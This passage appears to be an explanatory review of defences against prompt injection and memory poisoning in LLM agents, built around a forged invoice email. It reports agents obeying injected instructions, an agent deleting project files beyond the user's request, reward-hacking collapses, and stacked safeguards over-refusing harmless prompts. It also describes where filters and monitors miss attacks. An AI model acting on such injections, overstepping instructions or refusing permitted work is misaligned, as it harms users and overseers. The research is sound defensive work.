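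Sometimes the acting model has to see an answer to choose its next step, and the answer's format then limits how much an attacker can influence that choice. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker two options, a ten-digit number gives ten billion, and free text gives almost complete freedom. Jiang and colleagues describe FIDES, a 2025 system that hides some values and allows inspection of others in a restricted format.

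CaMeL adds policies to this separation. According to Dhouib and colleagues, it fixes the plan in advance and enforces the policies outside the model. One policy might allow payments only to account numbers from the company's database. If the reader returned a number from the email, the software could refuse the payment or ask the user to confirm it. This protection depends on someone having written the right policy. If no trusted record of the amount exists, a policy can't check it, and only the user could catch a mistake.

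In Zhang and Lu's AgentDojo tests, CaMeL kept attack success at or below 0.54 percent with all five models. But when there were no attacks, it completed only 34 percent of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 71 percent for the undefended agent. CaMeL's previously reported utility on AgentDojo was higher, perhaps because the set-up differed. The loss was largest in the travel tasks, where completion fell from 65 to 5 percent. Many of these tasks ask the agent to choose between options based on what it reads, which is difficult when the acting model can't read it. On AgentDyn, CaMeL again completed no tasks when there were no attacks.

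### Holding a memory entry until someone confirms it

PerMIT isolates untrusted content in long-term memory and provides a way to release it. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the acting model revise its plan using confirmed content. It trusts only what the user typed and exact values that someone has confirmed, and it stores all tool output in memory as untrusted.

Suppose the assistant fetches the email thread in March and the user asks it to pay the supplier in April:

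1. In March, the software stores the thread as untrusted. The acting model receives only an acknowledgement. It can have the reader write a summary, but the summary is untrusted too.
2. In April, the acting model asks the reader for the supplier's account number and receives a reference. The reference looks the same whether or not the reader found anything, so it reveals nothing about the memory's contents.
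3. The acting model calls the payment tool with the reference. This opens a confirmation gate, which displays the exact account number, its source and the user's instruction.
4. If the user rejects the number, the payment doesn't run. If the user accepts it, the software creates a trusted copy for use with the payment tool and leaves the original untrusted.

After that, the acting model can read the approved number and reuse it for payments without another check. The rest of the thread stays hidden.

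Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design and check the proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments:

- **Action Integrity:** every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that someone approved for that exact tool.
- **Reasoning Integrity:** if two runs start from the same trusted state, with the same typed inputs, randomness, displays and confirmation decisions, the acting model behaves identically in both, whatever the hidden untrusted content contains.

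The proofs assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored entries and shows the user exactly what it will release. They don't show that the user's decision is right. The gate will accurately display a forged notice of new bank details, and the user may be unable to tell that it is false.

An approval also covers more than the payment the user had in mind, because it is tied to one value and one tool but not to a purpose, a date or the other values in the call. If the user approves an account number for a $20 refund, the assistant could later send $1,200 to the same account without a new check on the number. The $1,200 would need its own approval unless the user had typed it, but that approval could also come from an earlier task. Louck's origin-bound gate is stricter because a user's approval covers only one exact action.

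Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email enters the agent's memory and is designed to make the agent leak private data in a later session. With undefended memory, success rates varied with the type of memory and reached 80 percent against Kimi-K2.5, 25 percent against GLM-5 and 20 percent against GPT-5.4, while no attack worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when PerMIT's gate accepted everything, the rates were only 10 percent for Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 and zero for the other two models. When an LLM decided what the gate accepted, no attack succeeded against any of the models.

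In this test, the gate could therefore prevent only the few attacks that still worked when it accepted everything. The sample also appears to be small. If each configuration had 20 cases, as in the benchmark's standard design, zero successful attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent.

The LLMs at the gate rejected between 8 and 32 percent of the harmless values they checked, depending on the combination of models. At the high end, a small Qwen verifier paired with Kimi-K2.5 reduced the main usefulness score from 90 to 50. The gate opened about once per harmless test task, and Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how much of a person's time or attention this would take.

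PerMIT can also let other users release content. Once an entry in a shared memory has enough approvals for a tool, others can use it with that tool without confirming it themselves. In the main example, the entry needs ten approvals, the attacker controls two accounts, and each honest reviewer catches 60 percent of poisoned entries. Eight honest reviewers would all have to miss the poison, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07 percent. A separate route for disputed entries raises the overall limit on the attacker's chance of success to 0.9 percent per attempt.

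This calculation holds only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. If all eight used the same model and made the same mistakes, the chance that they all missed the poison would be close to 40 percent. Jiang and colleagues also show in simulations that correlated errors raise the risk, and they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

### Admitting only what the task needs

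The policy can also run in reverse, so that nothing enters the agent's trusted context unless the task requires it. ATrust doesn't ask whether a passage is malicious. It asks whether the passage is relevant:

1. The trusted context starts with only the user's request.
2. When a tool returns an observation, a separate admission model splits it into self-contained pieces and labels each one related or unrelated to the task. It bases these labels on everything admitted so far.
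3. The system condenses the related pieces and adds them to the trusted context. It leaves out the rest, harmless or not.
4. The acting model uses the expanded context to choose its next step.

For the invoice, the admission model would let the $1,200 into the trusted context but leave out the greeting around it. It would also leave out a harmless notice about a fire drill. If the bank later sent a one-time code, the model could classify it as necessary because the trusted context would already show a payment under way. The admission model alone selects what to release, without human review.

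Zhang and Lu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for this job on 1,030 examples. The table gives their results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini as the acting model:

| Set-up | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 50.19% | 45.00% | 37.02% |
| ATrust | 3.61% | 43.33% | 46.20% |
| Trusted context fixed at the user's request | 14.04% | – | 42.58% |
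| Untrained GPT-4o-mini as admission model | 23.74% | 38.33% | 36.57% |
| Untrained Qwen3-Coder as admission model | 35.06% | 48.33% | 40.61% |

The drop in benign utility amounts to one task. The 9-point gain under attack is more substantial because it comes from 560 cases.

The untrained models did much worse at keeping attacks out, even though Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters and the trained model only about 4 billion. Zhang and Lu conclude that general-purpose models are themselves vulnerable to the injections they are supposed to exclude. The trained model's training data included injected instructions, some of which attempted to trigger unauthorised transfers. None of this data came from AgentDojo or AgentDyn, but training on the same general type of attack probably helped.

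Letting the trusted context grow mattered more for security than for usefulness. When the admission model compared everything with the original request alone, attack success rose from 3.61 to 14.04 percent, while utility under attack fell by less than 4 points. On the GitHub tasks, attack success rose from 2 to 22 percent. A fuller record of the task apparently makes it easier for the admission model to detect injected instructions.

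ATrust kept attack success between 0.2 and 4.5 percent across five acting models and both benchmarks. It raised utility under attack in eight of the ten model-benchmark combinations. In the other two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Kimi-K2.5 on AgentDojo, utility fell by 5 to 7 points.

Relevance checks are poor at catching false information. A forged notice of new bank details is clearly relevant to paying the supplier, so the admission model may well admit it. Once in the trusted context, the notice can also influence later decisions, and a second forged message that matches it may look even more relevant.

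*Prismata* (2026) describes software that sits between the agent and the browser. The software captures each web page after the browser has built it, works out which content to trust, and passes the agent a restricted copy. It doesn't alter the live page or require any changes from the site's developer.

In the main tests, which used three attack templates in WebArena's simulated websites, *Prismata* reduced average attack success from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. Task success without an attack fell from 29.9 to 26.6 percent, so the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks. Under attack, task success rose from 4.5 to 23.0 percent. Attacks therefore lowered task success by 3.6 points with *Prismata* and by 25.4 points without it.

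## Weighting rewards by trust

Filtering and quarantine limit what an agent reads, but if the agent also learns from its own work, an attack that gets past them once can affect later tasks. For example, the invoice assistant might obey a planted email and pay the attacker's account. The payment system would report a completed transfer, the training software would count the task as a success, and training would make the assistant more likely to do the same again. The assistant might also save a note that it can act on account changes announced by email.

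In the original invoice example, the filter missed 10 percent of injections and the assistant obeyed 40 percent of those, so the attack success rate was 4 percent. If training on rewarded mistakes raised that 40 percent to 80, the attack success rate would double to 8 percent. Testing the filter alone would not reveal the increase, because its miss rate would still be 10 percent.

A trust-weighted reward tries to prevent this by making the size of the training signal depend on trust. In its simplest form:

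weighted reward = *w* × *r*

Here *r* is the original reward and *w* is a trust score between 0 and 1.

A reward's weight can depend on who or what gave it. A check against the company's ledger might count in full, and a supplier's thank-you message at 0.2. This helps if an attacker can send false praise, but not if a check that is superficial but not compromised rewards the wrong payment. Alternatively, the weight can depend on what the agent read during the episode, so that any errand that relied on an outside email counts at 0.2. This reduces the effect of the superficial check's mistake, but it reduces the effect of a trusted accountant's correct verdict just as much.

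### A weaker penalty for obeying

Suppose the accountant discovers the payment to the attacker and gives the episode a reward of −1. The assistant had read an email with a trust of 0.2, so the weighted reward is −0.2. If the change to the model is proportional to the reward, it now takes five such episodes to change the model as much as one would have without the weight. Episodes with injections nearly always contain untrusted content, so this rule weakens the training that would teach the agent to ignore injections.

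One possible repair is to discount only positive rewards. Suppose the accountant catches 30 percent of wrong payments, which earn −1, and a superficial check gives the rest +1. Correct payments always earn +1. The average rewards are then:

| Rule | Obeying the injection | Ignoring it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weighting | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All rewards × 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
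| Only positive rewards × 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Discounting only positive rewards makes obedience a losing choice and preserves more of the difference. But anyone who can file a false complaint could then train the agent out of correct behaviour with full-strength penalties. Penalties should therefore keep their full weight only if they come from a trusted source.

### A weight that cancels out

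Many developers train LLMs with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four relied on the same email and the software multiplies their rewards by 0.2, the mean and standard deviation both fall to 0.1. The advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the trust weight has no effect.

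Software often adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in this example shrink by only 0.1 percent. Trust would have to fall to 0.0002 to halve them.

Dr.GRPO, a GRPO variant that Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weight does affect the advantages. In the example, they shrink from ±0.5 to ±0.1. With ordinary GRPO, a developer can get the same effect by multiplying the advantages by the trust weight after normalisation.

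### Learning not to read

The weight doesn't cancel when attempts in the same group rely on different content. Suppose two attempts both pay the invoice correctly, but one reads the supplier's email and the other doesn't. Their weighted rewards are 0.2 and 1, and GRPO turns these into advantages of −1 and +1. The model receives a full-strength signal against reading the email, although both attempts succeeded.

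Weighting rewards by trust can make the agent worse at its job. Suppose the assistant completes the errand 80 percent of the time when it reads the email thread, and 30 percent of the time when it guesses from old records. With a trust weight of 0.2 on the email thread, the average reward is 0.16 for reading and 0.30 for guessing, so the assistant learns to guess. Reading gets the higher reward only if the weight is above 0.375 (0.30/0.80).

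Weighting the advantages instead of the rewards solves this case. If half the attempts read the thread, the average reward is 0.55. Under the Dr.GRPO formula, used here to keep the arithmetic simple, the average advantage is +0.25 for reading and −0.25 for guessing. Multiplying the reading attempts' advantages by 0.2 lowers their average to +0.05, while guessing stays at −0.25, so the agent still learns to read, but more slowly.

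But this repair can conflict with the earlier one. Suppose guessing works 70 percent of the time instead of 30, and the software discounts positive advantages but leaves all negative ones at full strength. Reading then averages −0.11 and guessing −0.05, so the agent again learns not to read, even though reading works more often. The software can avoid this conflict by keeping full-strength penalties for verified security failures and discounting ordinary failures in the same way as successes.

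### Counting secondary rewards only after a trusted one

Li and colleagues propose a different way to limit a less trusted reward. Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG) selects one reward as the anchor and gives the others no credit unless the agent satisfies it:

TAG reward = *R*_anchor × (1 + Σ λ_k *R*_k) / (1 + Σ λ_k)

The sums run over the secondary rewards *R*_k, and each λ_k sets how much that reward can add. For the invoice assistant, the anchor could be a check that the ledger shows the right payee and amount, and the secondary reward could be a thank-you message. With λ = 1:

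| Outcome | Average of the two rewards | TAG reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Thank-you only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct payment only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who has just received $1,200 can easily send a thank-you message. Under TAG, that message earns the agent nothing.

Group normalisation can also cancel the seemingly simpler option of giving the thank-you a small fixed weight. Suppose none of eight attempts makes the correct payment, and two receive a thank-you worth 0.1. The normalised advantage of those two is +1.73, the same as if each thank-you had been worth 1. On hard tasks, a whole group often fails the main check, so the secondary reward controls the training however small its weight.

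Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with correctness as the main reward. The secondary reward was either for answering in under 200 tokens or for giving a negative number as the final answer. They chose the second because it is easy to earn and wrong for about 95 percent of the problems. The figures are the percentages of new problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts:

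| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, short | Qwen3-1.7B, negative | Qwen3-4B, short | Qwen3-4B, negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Both required | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| TAG | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

On Qwen3-1.7B, they also varied the weight of the reward for negative answers between 0.1 and 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but the model always ended up giving almost only negative answers. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 avoided the collapse when the reward was for negative answers, but not when it was for short ones. A developer who had tested that weight only with negative answers would have thought it safe. TAG stayed close to training on correctness alone and still made solutions 33 to 44 percent shorter when brevity was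 the secondary reward. Results on programming tasks were similar.

The proof behind TAG covers a much simpler situation, with no attacker. It assumes two yes-or-no rewards, a single prompt and three actions. One action always fails both rewards, another always earns the secondary reward, and the third is more likely to earn the main one. Training follows the average GRPO update, without sampling noise. The model ends up choosing the third action every time, whatever its starting preferences, provided that the main reward is the anchor, λ is positive, the main reward is attainable and the two rewards don't always come together.

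The choice of anchor is therefore crucial. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the reward that changes the model least, on the theory that rewards with shortcuts cause larger changes. This method chose the correctness reward in every setting they tested, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward. An operator who knows where each reward comes from could choose the anchor on that basis instead.

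Secondary rewards still have some influence even when the anchor is good. If all eight attempts satisfy the anchor, their TAG rewards differ only in the secondary reward, and normalisation again makes λ irrelevant. An attacker who sends thank-you messages only when the assistant also forwards the invoice to an outside address could then teach it to forward invoices. To prevent this, the anchor has to check for unauthorised side effects as well as the correct payment.

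### Learning which evaluators to trust

Sometimes no single reward is reliable enough to serve as the anchor for every episode, but the developer can afford an occasional trusted check. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, use such checks to learn how far to trust each evaluator. At each check, every evaluator's weight changes according to how far its rating *y* was from the trusted result *z*:

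new weight = old weight × exp(−η × |*y* − *z*|)

The software then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 and uses the weighted average of the ratings as the reward. The parameter η controls how quickly trust falls.

Suppose five evaluators rate payments from 0 to 1. Four collude and rate payments to the attacker 1, while the honest one rates them 0. With equal weights, such a payment earns a reward of 0.8. If every trusted check also gives 0 and η = 0.5, the reward falls to 0.47 after three checks and 0.03 after ten, whereas following the majority would keep rewarding the attacker's payments.

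Ghasemi and Crowley prove that biased evaluators lose influence exponentially fast, and say that the method recovers the right objective even when 80 percent of evaluators are adversarial. The proof assumes that every honest evaluator agrees with the checks better, on average, than any biased one. An evaluator who is accurate on what the developer checks and dishonest elsewhere would violate this assumption. A further theorem, about evaluators who adapt, assumes that the check is an unbiased estimate of the true reward. This is a strong assumption, because they elsewhere describe the checks as covering only simple, easily verified constraints.

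*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) weights the experience instead of the evaluator and uses no trusted checks. The system tracks how much the agent's policy drifts during learning, whether the agent keeps preferring the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. It groups experiences by these signs of stability and multiplies each one's contribution to the learning update by a trust weight. The weight changes slowly and can recover, so the system doesn't permanently discard experience that it wrongly gave a low weight.

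They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with random values replacing 30 percent of the rewards. The average score rose from 805 to 854, a small gain compared with the variation between runs, but the worst result improved from 383 to 634. When the corruption occurred only in certain states, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914.

Random rewards are much easier to defend against than an attacker who consistently rewards the same wrong action, because consistent feedback can make learning look stable. In a separate experiment in the same work, an image classifier trained on systematically wrong labels for two digits quickly became more certain of its predictions, and its uncertainty stayed low after the labels were corrected. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that internal signs are enough to stop fully adaptive attackers.

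A more direct solution is to take the reward from something the attacker can't influence. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for an LLM that controls a simulated power grid. A trusted simulator tries each proposed action on a copy of the grid and rejects it if it overloads a new line or makes an existing overload materially worse. They used the same verdicts as training rewards. With the gate removed, the trained model scored 0.844, compared with 0.778 before training, and no other reward they tested improved on the untrained model. An office assistant has no equally reliable simulator to check whether a supplier really changed banks.

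All this work concerns unreliable feedback, largely in control tasks. An injection can mislead an agent even when the feedback is accurate, because it changes what the agent tries to do before anyone scores the result.

### When accurate rewards teach the wrong lesson

Accurate rewards can also teach an agent to rely on other sources without learning which are reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small LLMs to solve problems after seeing the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5-3B reached 86.5 percent accuracy when it could see the peers' reasoning. When both peers were wrong at test time, accuracy fell to 48.7 percent, below the 64.9 percent the same model reached when trained without peers.

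The model had not learned which peer to trust either. When the two peers swapped roles at test time, its accuracy fell only to 81.1 percent. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 37 problems, so the drop may be only two answers, but the collapse when both peers were wrong is too large to dismiss. The proposed remedy is to have the model assess the peers' past answers before it sees the new question, and to add a reward for correctly naming the reliable peer. This reward requires training data in which the reliable peer is known. The peers in this experiment gave wrong answers rather than hidden instructions.

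Stored experience creates a similar problem without changing the model's parameters. Some agents summarise past tasks into general advice and retrieve it later. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *OEP* that individually correct examples can pass an agent's checks and still lead it to store harmful general rules. Attack success was above 50 percent in three domains for GPT-4o agents. Scoring each example accurately doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the generalisation.

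*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses the advice itself. In the paper's example, an unverified note says that routine cleanup means clearing the entire workspace, and the agent turns it into general advice. In a later session, a user asks the agent to delete only temporary files, and the agent deletes project files too.

ExpGuard learns to recognise such advice by measuring what it does:

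1. The developer saves the state of a task just before the agent would use a piece of advice.
2. The agent runs the task from that state once with the original advice and once with a version that an LLM has rewritten to remove its directions.
3. If the attack succeeds only with the original, the advice gets an attack-risk label. If the user's task succeeds only with the neutral version, it gets a task-failure label.
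4. A model learns to predict both risks from the advice, the new task, and a record of the actions and files from which the advice came.

ExpGuard scores each piece of advice as the agent retrieves it. If the larger of the two risks reaches a threshold, an LLM rewrites the advice and ExpGuard scores it again. It withholds advice that still scores too high after a set number of rewrites.

The paired runs address a weakness of trust-weighted episodes. Giving a low weight to everything that involved outside email discounts a harmless reminder as much as a successful attack, whereas the paired runs show whether a particular piece of advice changed the result. But they require an environment the developer can reset, so they cannot involve real payments.

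Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on three benchmarks. Each range covers the three benchmarks:

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PIGuard | Attack success, ExpGuard | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ExpGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct replacement of advice | 45–62% | 17–27% | 11–15% | 25–44% | 63–71% |
| MemoryGraft | 50–68% | 37–57% | 9–17% | 22–37% | 66–68% |
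| Sleeper Memory Poisoning | 53–72% | 46–64% | 14–27% | 19–38% | 60–64% |

PIGuard, which judges only the text, was much less effective against the last two attacks than against direct replacement.

ExpGuard still raises many false alarms. With its threshold set to flag 10 percent of harmless advice, it caught 69 to 76 percent of the risky advice. Because 7 to 16 percent of the advice in these tests was risky, about one-third to three-fifths of its flags would be correct. A false alarm leads to a rewrite instead of a deletion, which limits the damage, but a rewrite can still remove something useful.

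### Rewarding fidelity to the user's task

Training can also reward the desired behaviour directly, without estimating how much to trust each source. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RETA. A simulated attacker first generates a large set of injections. It earns rewards for successful attacks and for strategies that differ from its earlier ones, because a defender trained on many versions of one trick learns little about others.

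The defended model then trains on tasks that contain these injections. After each tool result, it reasons in writing about whether its next action follows from the user's request. Its rewards depend on whether, over the whole run, it rejects the injected task, completes the user's task, and produces that reasoning.

In the invoice example, RETA would reward the assistant for reading the thread, finding the $1,200 and paying the supplier despite the attacker's message. Avoiding the thread would earn little, because the assistant couldn't finish the errand. The penalty for obeying the attacker would be just as large even though the message came from a stranger. The written reasoning could be an easy secondary reward, the kind that caused collapses in Li and colleagues' experiments, but He and colleagues say the model is rewarded only when it meets both the security and usefulness requirements.

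RETA was tested on AgentDojo against six attacks that adapt to the defence. The average attack success rate was 2.92 percent on one model and 3.75 percent on the other, and no single attack reached 10 percent. Both models kept most of their usefulness, with and without attacks.

RETA needs training tasks in which the attacker's goal is specified and software can check whether the agent carried it out. A live assistant has no such labels. When it reads a notice of new bank details, nobody may know for weeks whether the notice was genuine. A trust weight might still help in such cases.

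None of RETA, ExpGuard or the work on unreliable feedback directly tests trust-weighted rewards against prompt injection. A useful test would train three copies of the same agent on the same mixture of clean and attacked tasks, one with unweighted rewards, one with trust-weighted rewards and one with a TAG reward. It would then compare attack success, benign utility and how often each copy reads the outside content its tasks require.

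## Why stacked filters protect less than their numbers suggest

Developers often combine these defences. The invoice assistant could screen each email with a classifier, send it to an LLM judge, and then check the proposed payment against written rules. If each of two filters misses 10 percent of attacks, only 1 percent will get past both if the misses are independent. But filters often miss the same attacks, so more than 1 percent can get past both.

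### Three ways to combine filters

Suppose the assistant has two filters, each with a 10 percent miss rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The software can block an observation if either filter flags it, as CAITLYN does with its scripts and LLM calls, or only if both flag it.

Under the "either" rule, an attack gets through only if both filters miss it. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and a correlation ρ between the misses:

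share of attacks that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If ρ = 0, this gives 1 percent. If ρ = 0.5, it gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. The second filter then misses 55 percent of the attacks that got past the first, not 10 percent. It still stops nearly half of them, so it may be worth having, but 5.5 times as many attacks get through as when ρ = 0.

The same formula works for false alarms:

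| Rule | Misses, ρ = 0 | Misses, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One filter | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Block if either flags | 1% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 14.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The "either" rule reduces misses at the cost of more false alarms, and the "both" rule does the reverse. Correlation weakens both effects.

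A cascade is a third option, in which a fast filter decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a slower judge. In the invented threshold table from earlier, 72 percent of attacks and 0.2 percent of harmless observations scored 0.95 or more, while 6 percent of attacks and 97 percent of harmless observations scored below 0.50. The software could block the top group, pass the bottom group, and send the rest to the judge. If the judge correctly classifies 90 percent of the attacks and 90 percent of the harmless observations it receives, the cascade misses 8.2 percent of attacks and raises false alarms on 0.48 percent of harmless observations. Both rates are lower than the 10 and 1 percent produced by the single threshold of 0.80, and the judge handles only about 3 percent of ordinary traffic. But even a perfect judge couldn't bring the miss rate below 6 percent, because the filter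 passes that share of attacks without sending them to the judge.

### Rules and judges on 560 dangerous actions

Two filters can miss the same attacks even if they share no code, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 80 percent of attacks are crude and both filters catch all of them. The other 20 percent are polite notices of new bank details, and each filter independently misses half of these. Each filter then misses 10 percent of all attacks. Together they miss 5 percent, not the 1 percent that multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

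Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much real filters overlap. The filters were AgentTrust's set of 174 hand-written rules and four LLM judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each filter rated 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block.

The rules missed 13.4 percent of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4 percent of the actions, and they actually both missed 1.3 percent (7 of 560). Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent would both have missed 1.1 percent if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2 percent (29 of 560). That is a correlation of about 0.43, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

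Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent filters:

equivalent filters = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two filters that each miss 10 percent and jointly miss 5.5 percent count as ln 0.055 / ln 0.10, or 1.26 filters. The results below count an action as missed if the filter only asked for human review:

| Stack | Equivalent independent filters |
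| --- | --- |
| Two judges | 1.22–1.44 |
| Four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 |

Four judges together were therefore worth less than two independent filters. The last figure is uncertain because only two actions got past all five filters. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. When Yang added a DeepSeek judge to the OpenAI judge on two of the three sets of actions, the pair was worth 1.26 independent filters.

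A filter's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which reduced their miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The original rules were much more useful. When added to each of the four possible groups of three judges, they caught 86 missed actions in total, compared with 22 when the remaining judge was added instead.

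That comparison depends on how the evaluator counts requests for human review. If these count as catches, the totals become 31 and 21. The OpenAI judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4 percent if those requests count as catches and 9.8 percent otherwise. A company with nobody available to review these actions should use the higher figure.

Yang found correlations close to zero between the failures of rules and judges, but the data were too limited to rule out a meaningful link. AgentTrust's developers had also tuned or patched the rules on two of the three sets of actions. On the third, which covers cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 53 percent of dangerous actions. Even if the two filters failed independently, rules with that miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

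Results were weaker again on 558 risky command-line snippets that another team had collected. Every filter missed most of them, and the misses in the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the filters.

### Seven safeguards against jailbreaks

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did use attacks aimed at each safeguard, but the attacks were jailbreaks, not prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce harmful content, so there are no instructions hidden in outside text and no tool calls. The attack success rates therefore don't carry over to agents, but how the safeguards combined is still informative.

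One study tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open-weight model, with 100 harmful requests. An automated search, run three times, looked for wording that would get each request past each safeguard. Without a safeguard, 74 percent of attempts succeeded. Five safeguards left the rate between 72 and 75 percent: a perplexity-type filter, a check for unusual tokens, two classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. A sixth, which alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the responses, reduced the rate to 65 percent. The seventh, a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and responses, reduced it to 3 percent. A second attack, in which another model rewrote the prompts, succeeded against the guard model in 19 percent of attempts.

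They then attacked whole stacks. The "expected" column below gives the share of requests that succeeded against every member when the members were tested separately:

| Stack | Expected | Measured | Strongest member alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Perplexity-type filter and token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both activation classifiers | 67% | 75% | 73% |
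| Activation classifier and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token check and voting | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-member stack did better than its strongest member, but the improvement was less than half of what the separate tests predicted. Adding six safeguards to the guard model made no detectable difference. On Llama-2, a more strongly protected model, the six-member stack let through 6.3 percent of attempts, compared with a predicted 1.3 percent.

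Chance explains much of the gap on Vicuna. The search is random, so a request that fails in one run may succeed in the next. Success in two separate runs against the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both runs would succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67 percent of requests. The expected rate for the two activation classifiers is the same, even though these runs involve no safeguard. Comparing separate runs can therefore make two ineffective filters appear to offer protection when stacked.

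The same problem affects estimates of correlation. The correlations between the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but differences in how easily the model answered each request accounted for 71 percent of the average correlation, and two runs with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. The high correlations are therefore limited evidence of a shared weakness. When Alotaibi and Ahmed instead gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, two safeguards blocked none, so both passed on the model's own responses and their correlation was 1.0.

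Stacking also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Out of 100 harmless prompts, the undefended model refused 8 and the guard model setup refused 26. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 different prompts between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. These 23 refusals were possible because some safeguards changed the prompt or the response that others then worked with, which can't happen when filters only inspect the same fixed text.

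### What removing a layer measures

Many developers estimate a layer's contribution by removing it and repeating the test, a method called ablation. This can understate what filters contribute when they catch many of the same attacks. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, removing either filter raises misses from 5.5 to 10 percent, so each appears to contribute only 4.5 percentage points, even though together they stop 94.5 percent of attacks. If the two filters were identical, removing either one would change nothing, and both would appear to contribute nothing.

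The measured effect of removing a layer from a cascade also depends on what happens to the inputs that layer would have judged. Suppose 100 borderline emails reach the judge and 97 are attacks. If the software passes all 100 when the judge is off, 97 attacks get through and the judge appears essential. But a rule that blocks all borderline emails would stop the same 97 attacks. Even a perfect judge would improve on that rule only by letting the three harmless emails through.

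Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found an extreme case of this in BARBICAN, a gateway their group built to screen an agent's tool calls. Its early layers decide the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier. The gateway blocks any input the classifier labels "malicious". It releases an input labelled "benign" only if further conditions hold, and otherwise blocks it by default.

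They ran 25,000 prompts through the gateway, half of them malicious. The classifier received 7,453, and 97 percent of those were attacks. They then switched it off in three ways:

| Treatment of the borderline prompts | Decisions that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Allow them, subject to a later check | 674 |
| Leave them unresolved, so that the default blocks most of them | 135 |
| Use the gateway's own fallback, which treats them as malicious | 12 |

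The classifier's apparent contribution varied 56-fold, depending only on how they defined "off". So they also tried substitution, which keeps the layer in place but fixes its answer. Fixing the answer as "benign" changed 140 decisions, all for the worse, whereas "malicious" changed only 12, all for the better. In this position, always answering "malicious" was therefore better than using the real classifier.

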